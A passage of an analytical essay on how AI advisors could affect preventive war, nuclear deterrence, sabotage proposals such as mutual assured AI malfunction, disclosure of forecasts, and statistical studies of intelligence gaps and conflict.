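A's temporary strength could also come from having better advisors. Suppose that A and B would be evenly matched with equally good advisors, and that B will catch up next year. In the two-prize example, A attacks only if better advice alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to more than 0.75. The threshold is the same in Powell's version when war destroys a fifth of the value.

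The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that superior intelligence could do so much against a capable opponent. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger 2025) argues that each side in a war learns to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist often loses. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had understood sooner and moved their forces toward the Ardennes, they could have encircled the attackers. An AI advisor might have found the German plan faster, but the plan would still have been a gamble. Weisiger also expects new military AI to have blind spots that an enemy could find and exploit.

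He does not estimate odds, and his argument is about militaries that can adapt. He accepts that an army unprepared for modern battle would fall further behind one that uses AI well. He thinks cyber conflict is the most plausible area for a large advantage, but notes that attackers have no reliable way into systems physically disconnected from networks.

The lead's duration matters as much as its size. Powell reports that the average war between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months, so a six-month lead would run out long before an average war ended. Suppose the lead raised A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 while it lasted, and the first six months counted for 40 percent of the outcome. A's overall chance would be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62, too low for A to attack in either model. This arithmetic is crude. An attacker that expected to win in a few weeks would use 0.8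 instead, so a short lead is most dangerous when the leader who holds it expects a short war.

It is hard to say how long a real lead would last, because comparisons of commercial models leave out governments' secret data and unreleased models. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. They also note the view that espionage would make any lead short-lived.

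Release policy also affects how long a lead lasts. When a developer sells a model worldwide, two rivals can have it within weeks of each other. If the developer supplies it to only one government, the gap lasts until the restriction ends or someone steals or matches the model. If the developer also announces a date for general release, the favoured government knows roughly when its lead will end, and the formal models predict that it will be tempted to attack before then. An indefinite restriction removes the deadline, but the excluded state may then fear that the gap will grow.

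The government that is ahead also has to believe that its lead is ending. Stanley's claim that American technology will "stay ahead" suggests that Washington does not believe this. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr similarly writes that American officials assume they can keep their lead. Mazarr adds that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If so, neither government currently sees a closing window of opportunity, though a sudden advance could change that.

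The state that is behind might instead consider destroying the advisor. A bomb can set back a reactor for years, but a trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy to many places. Destroying data centres would slow the training of better models and limit how many copies could run, but advising one head of government takes far less computing than training the model did. The political scientist Karl Mueller lists chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves, and the researchers and investors behind them as possible targets in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. An attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination. None of these would reliably remove an advisor already in use, and feeding it false information might do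 more harm at less risk.

Most of Mueller's chapter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that does a broad range of important tasks better than people and can improve itself. A state that feared losing the race to build AGI might attack the leader's programme. Citing a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, he adds that a state that already had AGI might attack to preserve its advantage. The same logic could apply to less capable AI, but a government with a somewhat better forecaster would have a much smaller advantage to preserve.

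Rivals might avoid a war over a temporary lead by bargaining over the lead itself. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) shows, in a model with complete information, that shifts in power never lead to war when states can negotiate over what determines their power, for example by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. In the two-prize example, B could prevent the war by limiting its growth so that A's chance of winning fell to 0.4 instead of 0.3. B would still get 0.7 next year, more than the 0.5 it expects from war.

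A government that leads in AI advisors could offer its rival access to the same system. But it could withdraw the access later, and few governments would trust advice from a system that an enemy runs. Rivals could also agree to limit AI, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military uses of AI overlap so closely that checking compliance would require inspectors to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets.

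### What nuclear weapons change

Powell's condition implies that no shift in power would justify a preventive war that destroyed half of what the sides were fighting over. Fearon reaches a related conclusion about AI and nuclear-armed states in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" loosely to cover everything from current language models to systems far beyond human ability, so his argument also applies to AI advisors.

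Fearon argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. AI could undo this only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right with no realistic test beforehand, and the other side could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from networks, or hide weapons in new places. He suggests that even a state facing a perfect missile shield might smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country.

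Fearon also argues that there are limits to what an AI advisor could foresee. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose an attack route, no advisor can predict the choice, at least until the order goes out. Nor could any system predict with certainty whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year, because too many small interactions affect the outcome. An advisor could give probabilities instead, but leaders would have almost no comparable events on which to test them. Fearon concludes that it would be very hard to tell whether an AI system's military forecasts were better than existing ones or badly misleading. A leader who cannot tell which is true has a weak basis for gambling on a temporary lead.

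In his account, nuclear powers can still go to war. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win the auction even if it is weaker. If he is right, an advisor that accurately judged how much a rival cared might be more useful in such a crisis than one that planned battles well, and the danger would again come from private information.

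Fearon thinks AI could matter more in conflicts with states that have no nuclear weapons and in disputes over marginal territory. He gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also worries that one side might be able to find every enemy intrusion in its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications, which could greatly strengthen a conventional attack in the short run. If both sides had similar cyber abilities, neither could be sure its own systems would work, and he thinks this might mildly favour peace.

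The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with an AI lead could then quickly build what it needed to attack an enemy's nuclear forces, and a weaker one would struggle to build countermeasures in time. An advisor gap alone would not produce this industrial change. But the forecast challenges Fearon's assumption that the other side will usually be able to respond.

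Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a first strike might make states quick to shoot in a crisis, even if the fear is mistaken. Fearon considers mutual fear in a crisis a more likely danger than a planned first strike.

### Threatening sabotage or preparing to withstand it

One proposal would use the threat of preventive action to keep any state from gaining a decisive lead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. As Mazarr describes it, rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, using methods that range from covert interference with model training to physical attacks on data centres. The three argue that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". They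 expect the threat to work somewhat as mutual assured destruction did in the Cold War, when each side held back because the other could retaliate.

This resembles the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's model, where the threat of attack deters a state from investing in a large shift in power. That case requires the rival to see the investment, and Mazarr doubts that either superpower could see the other's. He thinks intelligence on the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to strike. In an earlier response to the proposal, he and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near paranoia.

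He also questions whether the threat is believable. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that a state that raced ahead before the attack might be able to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues add that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think a state might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

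Root's game-theoretic study for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), gives the proposal's premise some support but doesn't make the proposal look attractive. It models the rivalry between the United States and China as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Both end up sabotaging, although mutual cooperation would bring the most growth. Root finds that repeated play, decisive new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry worse. Cooperation can become possible when the model includes growing risks to both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

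Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the two governments would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also watch those programmes closely and keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind. The strategy relies mainly on resilience, which means dispersing, hiding and hardening AI systems and preparing society to keep working through disruption. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prepare to withstand a rival's advances rather than try to win the race or slow it.

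In the two-prize example, resilience reduces the fall from p1 to p2, because a rival's advance does less damage to a prepared state. This addresses the cause of preventive war more directly than a promise does, and Mazarr concedes that promises would not be enough when Washington and Beijing trust each other so little. His plan also depends on AI advancing, as he expects, in many uneven steps that give neither side a sudden, comprehensive advantage. Powell's models give some reason to think that gradual shifts are safer, but they cannot show that AI will develop gradually. Secrecy could also be a problem, because hiding AI systems protects them from attack but makes it harder for a rival to see that no dangerous shift is under way.

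## Whether to reveal a better advisor in order to deter

Secrecy also prevents a lead from deterring anyone. If A has never heard of B's excellent advisor, A will set its demands as though the advisor did not exist. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) write in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that "secret capabilities cannot deter." They illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a bomb that will destroy the world if the country is attacked, but an American general orders an attack before Moscow has told anyone about the bomb. But if B describes its advisor in enough detail to worry A, A may learn how to deceive the advisor or hide from it.

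B also has to decide what to reveal. Revealing that it has the advisor, as the United States does with Agent Network, changes how boldly A bargains. Revealing a forecast, for example that an invasion by A would fail, changes A's view of the odds if A believes it. Revealing how the advisor works, including which intelligence it draws on, helps A to defeat it. A forecast often gives away something about its source, so B may not be able to reveal a forecast and keep the advisor's workings secret.

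### When B gains from disclosure

In the single-demand game with the earlier numbers, B would not want A to know about its advisor. A's chance of winning is 0.4 or 0.7, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. War happens half the time whether or not A knows about the advisor, but B's average payoff is 0.425 if it hides the advisor and 0.35 if it reveals that it has one.

Now suppose that war costs each side 0.2. If A doesn't know about B's advisor, it relies on its average chance of winning, 0.55, and demands 0.75. B accepts if A is strong. If A is weak, B fights, because it expects 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from war and only 0.25 from accepting. B's average is 0.325. If B reveals the advisor, A can demand 0.9, which B accepts only if A is strong, or 0.6, which B always accepts. The higher demand is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 to A, so A demands 0.6. This removes the risk of war and raises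 B's average to 0.4.

B gains by revealing its advisor if war costs each side more than 0.15, and loses if it costs less. At 0.15, the total cost of war equals the spread between B's two estimates. While A is unaware of B's better advisor, raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.2 a side doesn't make war less likely, because A doesn't know that it is taking a risk.

| Cost of war to each side | What B reveals | Chance of war | A's average result | B's average result |
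|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nothing | 1/2 | 0.475 | 0.425 |
| 0.1 | That it has the advisor | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | Every forecast, with proof | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | Nothing | 1/2 | 0.475 | 0.325 |
| 0.2 | That it has the advisor | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | Every forecast, with proof | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

When war is costly, B has a reason to claim an advisor that it doesn't have, so A should doubt the claim. An ignorant B gets 0.25 if A knows that it is ignorant, but 0.4 if A believes in the advisor and plays safe. If A thinks the advisor is real with probability h, demanding 0.75 is worth 0.75 − 0.275h to A, which is more than the safe 0.6 until h reaches about 0.55. To deter A from demanding 0.75, B must therefore convince A that the advisor is at least about 55% likely to be real.

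Proving every forecast would end the risk of war at either cost, but B would rarely want to do it, because whenever A was strong, B would be proving its own weakness. B would prefer to publish only the forecasts that favour it, which works until A learns to treat silence as a sign that A is strong.

A state that proves its forecast is favourable can lose its advantage by doing so. Suppose that each side loses 0.1 by going to war, and that A is weak because of a fault in its supply lines that only B's advisor has noticed. If B points out the fault, A will repair it, raise its chance of winning to 0.7 and demand 0.8. That would leave B with 0.2, but fighting A before the repair is worth 0.5 to B. B therefore says nothing and fights. Both sides would do better if A took 0.4 and left B 0.6, but A cannot credibly promise to leave the fault alone. Gartzke and Lindsay cite Japan's attack on Pearl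 Harbor as an example. Japan could not warn the United States of what it was able to do, because the Americans could not promise not to disperse their fleet.

People may not respond to such information as strongly as A does in the game. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes an experiment in which the institute gave 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience a fictional crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. It told one group how advanced the rival's AI was and left the other uncertain. The groups' first responses did not differ significantly, but the uncertain group made more use of diplomacy and wanted both sides to understand each other's AI better. With so few players, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it did not test what happens when a rival reveals its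 AI on purpose.

### Which secrets states show

Governments faced the same dilemma with earlier secret capabilities. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, distinguish ordinary weapons, such as a new tank, which still work after an enemy learns about them, from clandestine capabilities, which may stop working. In the 1960s, the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability.

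Green and Long suggest that before revealing a capability, a government should ask whether it could replace the capability and whether the enemy could counter it. They describe CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the case for hiding it was strong. By contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released its intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways to collect this intelligence, and changing their procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

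Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that states in long peacetime rivalries have more reason to reveal secret capabilities than scholars had mostly assumed. Drawing on the history of American antisubmarine warfare, they argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the enemy can respond.

Parts of an AI advisor fall on both sides of this line. Many governments can buy a similar commercial model, so announcing that one is in use reveals little. Access to a particular intercepted channel or a source in a ministry is much harder to replace, and a rival may be able to cut it off in a day. Green and Long's argument suggests that governments will advertise their advisors and hide the advisors' sources. American publicity about GenAI.mil and Agent Network fits this, although bureaucratic pride would explain it equally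 well.

A government may also be able to show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Holmes (2020), reviewing their article in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same approach but warns that appearances can mislead. Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennae on deck and looked formidable, while American ships with better technology hid their missiles in the hull and looked weak. He adds that forces perform badly with secret equipment they have not practised with. A leader who first sees a secret AI advisor during a crisis might not know when to trust it.

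Cyber weapons show how hard the middle course can be. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a cyber threat detailed enough to be believed also tells the target what to repair, while a vague one looks like a bluff. The Stuxnet software that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the security holes it used within weeks of its discovery. A reputation for skill may still deter, and Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably gained some deterrence from the unintended exposure of Stuxnet.

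The worst danger they see is an attacker secretly disabling a rival's nuclear command system. The attacker then knows the rival's deterrent no longer works, while the rival keeps making threats as though it did. An advisor that could locate a rival's hidden missiles would create the same problem, because revealing the advisor would prompt the rival to move the missiles.

### Reasons to look weak

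In the single-demand game, B's only reason for secrecy is that A will demand too little if it underestimates B's knowledge. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) studies another reason, the military value of surprise. In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to keep American forces from overrunning North Korea. It sent warnings through a diplomatic channel that Washington distrusted, while more than 300,000 of its troops crossed into Korea by night. American commanders estimated that they faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" and launched an offensive on 24 November, which the Chinese army defeated. If China had revealed its army, it might have deterred the American offensive, but it would also have exposed the army to American air power.

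In Slantchev's model, a state that may be strong or weak makes a demand. Its opponent can accept, or refuse and then decide whether to pay for extra forces before the war. A strong state wants the opponent to believe it is strong during bargaining but to doubt this if they fight, so it sometimes makes the modest demand that a weak state would make.

Suppose two states dispute a stake worth 1. A strong state would beat an unprepared opponent 80 percent of the time and a prepared one 50 percent of the time, while a weak state would win 40 percent and 35 percent of the time. War costs each side 0.1, and preparing costs the opponent another 0.1. The opponent will prepare only if it thinks the chance that the state is strong is above 20 percent. If the odds are even at first, the weak state in the model demands 0.58, and the opponent accepts. The strong state demands 0.7 three times in four, and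 the opponent refuses that demand 40 percent of the time and prepares for war. One time in four, the strong state hides its strength by demanding only 0.58.

If surprise becomes more valuable, so that the strong state would beat an unprepared opponent 90 percent of the time, it pretends to be weak only one time in six. The opponent has more to lose from being caught unprepared, so it prepares on less suspicion. If the strong state would do worse with the modest demand than in a war against a prepared opponent, it pretends to be weak in the hope that the opponent will refuse the demand and fight unprepared.

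A state that has said nothing about a better advisor may therefore still have one. The model assumes that the opponent can respond in time with more troops. An advisor that planned a surprise attack would also be worth hiding, but one useful only for judging what a rival would accept might offer little surprise on the battlefield.

### What disclosure does to an AI race

Revealing an advisor also shows a rival where it stands in the competition to build better ones. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI. Each state has a level of research ability and chooses how much effort to put into safety. Effort spent on safety lowers its performance in the race. The winner uses the technology and, if it neglected safety, may cause a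 disaster that harms both states.

The effect of disclosure depends on how reliably the better performer wins, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. When states know each other's ability, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety to get ahead. Public knowledge is safer than secrecy unless decisiveness is high. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the two are equally risky at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 percent. On this scale, full safety lowers performance by 1.

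The danger of knowing that rivals are nearly equal is clearest in the limiting case where the better performer always wins. If each state values a rival's safe victory only a tenth as much as its own, a leader that knows its rival is 0.45 behind in ability accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the rival is only 0.09 behind, the leader accepts a 90 percent chance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects in history. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Washington that the race was close, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had let run late. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. But secrecy could also make a race worse. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965,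 even though it learned in 1961 that the Soviets had only four to its own forty.

These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because nobody can measure decisiveness. The disaster in the model is also an accident rather than a war. With AI advisors, the danger is likely to be that a government learns it is slightly behind and puts an untested system into service. Hegseth has judged moving too slowly to be riskier than imperfect alignment, which is the attitude the model would predict in a close race.

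### The American disclosures of 2021–22

The most extensive recent example of a government revealing its forecasts to deter a war involved human analysts, but an AI advisor's forecasts would raise the same problems. In the autumn of 2021, Russia massed troops near Ukraine for the second time that year, and American intelligence agencies came to believe that President Vladimir Putin was preparing a large invasion. President Joe Biden first warned Russia privately, sending CIA director William Burns to Moscow in early November to tell the Kremlin what the United States had seen and how it would respond.

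Washington then made more and more of its intelligence public. On 3 December *The Washington Post*, citing American officials and an intelligence document, reported that Russia was planning an offensive that could begin early in 2022 with as many as 175,000 troops. In January the White House said that Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on its own proxy forces as a pretext. Britain named a Ukrainian politician whom Moscow was considering to lead a puppet government. On 3 February American officials described a Russian plan to film a fake atrocity with corpses and actors playing mourners. Two weeks later Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council to expect a manufactured pretext, theatrical emergency meetings in Moscow, missile strikes and cyberattacks, and then an advance on targets that included Kyiv. Russia invaded on 24 February.

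The disclosures gave the agencies' conclusions but very little about how they had reached them, which protected sources but made the claims less credible. When a reporter asked for evidence of the fake video, the State Department's spokesman replied that the declassified statement was the evidence. Many people remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, publicly complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic. The head of the French armed forces, General Thierry Burkhard, later said that his country's intelligence services had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much for Putin to try it. The French were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Putin recognized it.

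The Americans made nearly the opposite mistake. They predicted the attack correctly but expected Ukraine's defence to collapse, and officials reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv might fall within 72 hours. In March Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong.

Russian leaders were badly advised on the same question. Burns told Congress in March that Putin had gone to war believing that Ukraine was weak, that his modernised army would win quickly and easily, and that Europe would not respond strongly. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, later concluded that the Russian plan allowed ten days for the invasion. According to press investigations, the security service responsible for Ukraine had told the Kremlin that the government in Kyiv would fall quickly.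 Advisors may also have been afraid to disagree. Three days before the invasion, Putin humiliated his foreign intelligence chief at a televised meeting for hesitating over a question about Ukraine's separatist regions.

Washington had therefore revealed the forecast least likely to change Putin's mind, since he already knew his own plans. The disclosures spoiled some of his pretexts and probably helped the allies agree on sanctions and weapons sooner, but he learned nothing from them about whether the invasion would succeed. A credible forecast that Kyiv would hold might have mattered more, but Washington did not have one. Publishing what it did believe about the fighting might have encouraged him.

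One case cannot show that disclosure never deters. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine, so the threat behind the disclosures was mainly economic. Even if the Kremlin had been better informed, it might have dismissed a gloomy American forecast as propaganda, because Washington would have wanted to discourage the invasion whatever its analysts believed.

### Sealed forecasts as proof

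A public record of correct forecasts would be harder to dismiss. But publishing a forecast before the event can reveal sources or change what the rival does, and publishing it only afterwards proves nothing. B can avoid both problems with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the fingerprint or write a second file that matches it. B can therefore publish the fingerprint of a forecast before the event and the forecast itself afterwards, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check that B has not altered the text. B should add a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise A could guess likely forecasts, compute their fingerprints and see which one matches.

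The method proves that the file existed on a certain date, but not that B believed the forecast or sealed no others. Suppose B wants to look like a perfect forecaster of ten events, each of which will either happen or not. There are 1,024 (2^10) possible combinations of outcomes. B can write one file for each, publish all the fingerprints under different names, and later open only the file that turned out to be right. This takes a computer less than a second and requires no forecasting skill.

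A workable rule would therefore have to limit the number of attempts. The two rivals, or a neutral body, would fix the list of questions in advance. Each government would register one signed fingerprint covering its probabilities for the whole list, and all would open their files on a set date. An unopened file would count as wrong on every question. With ten yes-or-no questions, a government that guessed would have one chance in 1,024 of getting them all right. The rule would also have to limit the number of participants, because at least one of a thousand guessers would probably succeed by luck.

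Fixing the questions in advance also prevents a government from leaving out its mistakes. If Washington had sealed its predictions about Ukraine in November 2021 and included only the invasion, its record would have looked brilliant. If it had also been required to predict whether Kyiv would fall within a month, the record might have shown a failure as well as a success.

A sealed forecast can also be tested more fairly than an open warning. Blinken told the Security Council that he would gladly accept criticism if Russia did not invade, but if it had not, nobody could have known whether the forecast had been wrong or the warning had worked. A sealed forecast does not affect the rival's behaviour, which avoids this problem but also means that it cannot deter the war it predicts. Its value comes in the next crisis, when A can look at B's record.

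B could build a long record by forecasting elections, prices and other countries' wars, without revealing anything about A, but success on those questions might not carry over to a war with A. Even with an excellent record, B could lie about its current forecast, because winning a large dispute may be worth more to B than its reputation.

The record would still let A judge whether B's advisor is more likely than not to be good, which is what matters in the game. B might not want A to be able to judge this. At war costs of 0.1 a side, B does better when A is unaware of the advisor, so a government that expected low war costs would have reason to stay off the register.

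## Statistics of past disputes: information gaps and the onset of conflict

Some governments have long known much more about their rivals than their rivals knew about them, so researchers can check whether such gaps coincided with more or less conflict. They mostly use records of militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. A typical study records whether a dispute began between each pair of states in each year, then estimates how the risk changes with one feature of the pair while holding others, such as distance and relative power, constant. Nobody has such data on AI advisors, so the nearest substitutes are records of which states had spy satellites or secret allies, and measures of how predictable a war was.

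### Reconnaissance satellites

Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, studied high-casualty disputes between 1950 and 2010. Pairs of states were significantly less likely to get into a serious dispute if either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and especially if both did.

The result for one-sided pairs is more surprising, since satellites should help an attacker find weak points. In an essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, Early and Gartzke attribute it to how unusually open this kind of spying is. A state that discovers a human spy or a breach of its computers can close the leak, but it cannot easily hide an army from a satellite, and interfering with the satellite might start a war. Both sides therefore know about the advantage and can account for it when they bargain. Early and Gartzke expect such advantages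 to usually lead to concessions. A secret advantage is more dangerous because the enemy would fix its weakness if it found out, so the state that holds the secret is tempted to use it in an attack. Satellites also make a surprise attack less likely to succeed, so states have less reason to strike first out of fear.

Early and Gartzke also explain why statistics so often show no link between technology and war. As in the bargaining model, a new capability may change the terms of peaceful deals without changing the number of wars.

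The main threat to Early and Gartzke's result is that satellite owners were unusual states. The United States and the Soviet Union launched nearly all satellites before 1990, and most of the early owners of reconnaissance satellites had nuclear weapons. Other states had good reasons to avoid a bloody dispute with them, whatever they could see from space. Early and Gartzke wrote on the political science website Good Authority that the result holds after accounting for factors such as alliances, power and proximity. But the indexes of power commonly used in political science count things like soldiers, steel output and population, which poorly measure technical skill or the quality of an intelligence service. The finding about pairs where both states had satellites also rests on few cases, since even five owners make only ten pairs.

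In the Good Authority article, published shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Early and Gartzke argued that the loss of surprise could give Putin pause, though they warned that exposure is not always enough to stop an aggressor. Russia invaded even though the whole world could watch the buildup. One war cannot refute a claim about average risk, but this one illustrates a limit they had pointed out, that satellites can show what a state is doing but not why. Satellites also could not show how hard Ukraine would fight, which Moscow and Washington both misjudged.

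Early and Gartzke also ran a limited test of commercial satellite imagery, which gives states without satellites some of the same information. The results suggested that such imagery also reduces the risk of attack, but the data cover only about a decade in which it was widely available.

### Secret allies

Before the age of satellites, a state could gain a large hidden advantage by signing a secret alliance. In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used these alliances to test whether mutual optimism causes conflict. According to the summary in Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities are stronger than its opponent expects, and Bas and Schub concluded that the resulting optimism is a significant cause of conflict.

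A secret ally resembles a hidden advisor gap, but the size of the effect would not carry over, because an ally can bring a whole army while an advisor mostly helps a state use the army it has.

The main difficulty is that states do not sign secret pacts at random. A government that already plans to attack has a reason to hide its allies, so the plan could explain both the secrecy and the war. Other motives for secrecy make this less worrying. *The logic of secret alliances* (2025) argues that states hide alliances because a public one may reveal how the members' interests line up. According to *Secrecy among Friends*, a state that has made a secret alliance tends to keep its later ones secret too. Secrecy that comes from habit doesn't signal a planned attack. But habit cannot explain a state's first secret pact, and the wish to hide common interests may itself arise when a conflict is near.

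### How predictable the war was

A better advisor should make the outcome of a war easier to predict, at least for its owner. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, found that war is more likely when its outcome is easier to predict. Political scientists had long thought the opposite, because two equally strong states, neither sure of winning, seemed more likely to fight. Bas and Schub argue that equality between two states is a poor measure of uncertainty because other states may join the war.

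Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, and that A has a strength of 2 and B of 1. If they fight alone, A's chance is 0.67. If a third state with a strength of 2 might join either side, A's chance is 0.4 if that state helps B and 0.8 if it helps A. If the third state's strength is only 0.2, those chances are about 0.63 and 0.69. Uncertainty is therefore highest when several states are about equally strong. Bas and Schub built a measure on this principle, giving more weight to stronger states. They tested it against records of disputes, adjusting for regime type, rivalry, alliances and shared borders, among other things.

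In a representative result, *When Does War Transpire?* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) reports that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of uncertainty cut the probability of conflict from 15.6 to 9.7 percent and the expected number of conflicts a year from around 11 to less than 1. These two estimates differ so much that the size of the effect must depend heavily on the statistical model. Within regions, the expected yearly number fell to about a quarter, but the effect on the probability of conflict was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. The balance among the great powers also changes slowly, so the uncertainty measure may partly capture other differences between eras.

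The finding is consistent with the secret-alliance paper because it concerns uncertainty that both sides share, while a secret ally gives one side knowledge that the other lacks. The formal models also predict peace when neither side knows who is stronger.

It does suggest a danger in advisors that make one side surer of the result. In the example above, if the third state is equally likely to join either side, A's average chance of winning is 0.6. A leader who will attack only with a chance above 0.7 holds back. If an advisor can tell in advance which side the third state will join, the same leader attacks half the time. A bolder leader, who would attack at any chance above 0.5, always attacks without the advisor but only half the time with it. Bas and Schub's finding that uncertainty goes with fewer conflicts suggests that cautious leaders are more common, and that removing an attacker's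 doubts would on balance lead to more attacks. However, their measure reflects how hard outcomes were to predict from the distribution of power, not what leaders believed.

Disagreement between rivals about third parties is more dangerous than uncertainty they share. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) links domestic uncertainty to inconsistent estimates of rivals' strength and resolve, which make leaders more likely to fight. The rivals' AI advisors could have the same effect if they gave opposite forecasts of an ally's next election.

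### What leaders heard from their officials

Schub's *Are You Certain?* measures certainty more directly, using declassified documents that show what officials told American presidents in private. The documents cover 44 occasions between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations when the United States could have used force. For each occasion, Schub had texts by roughly nine speakers, totaling about 2,000 words, and he used a dictionary of words to score how certain they sounded. In one memo, from April 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird warned President Nixon that the United States was more likely to lose aircraft in air strikes on North Korea than the military's papers implied.

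The effect of greater certainty on the likelihood of conflict depended on who was certain. State Department officials sounded less certain than their colleagues in the same crisis. The results supported Schub's claim that certainty promotes peace when the evidence justifies it, but can make war more likely when a president leaves diplomats out or has no combat experience. He attributes the greater risk of war to overprecision, the habit of treating an estimate as more exact than it is. In the published version, *Certainty and War*, Schub argues that overprecision leads states to demand too much. As a remedy, he points to advice from people who study an adversary's politics as well as its forces.

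The study has only 44 cases, which is few for a test that also adjusts for the enemy's capabilities, regime and distance and for the president's party and age. The comparison by combat experience rests on only five presidents. The study covers one powerful country and does not measure what that country's opponents believed. Even so, it gives some reason to worry about an advisor that relies mainly on counts of enemy equipment and reports its conclusions with great confidence.

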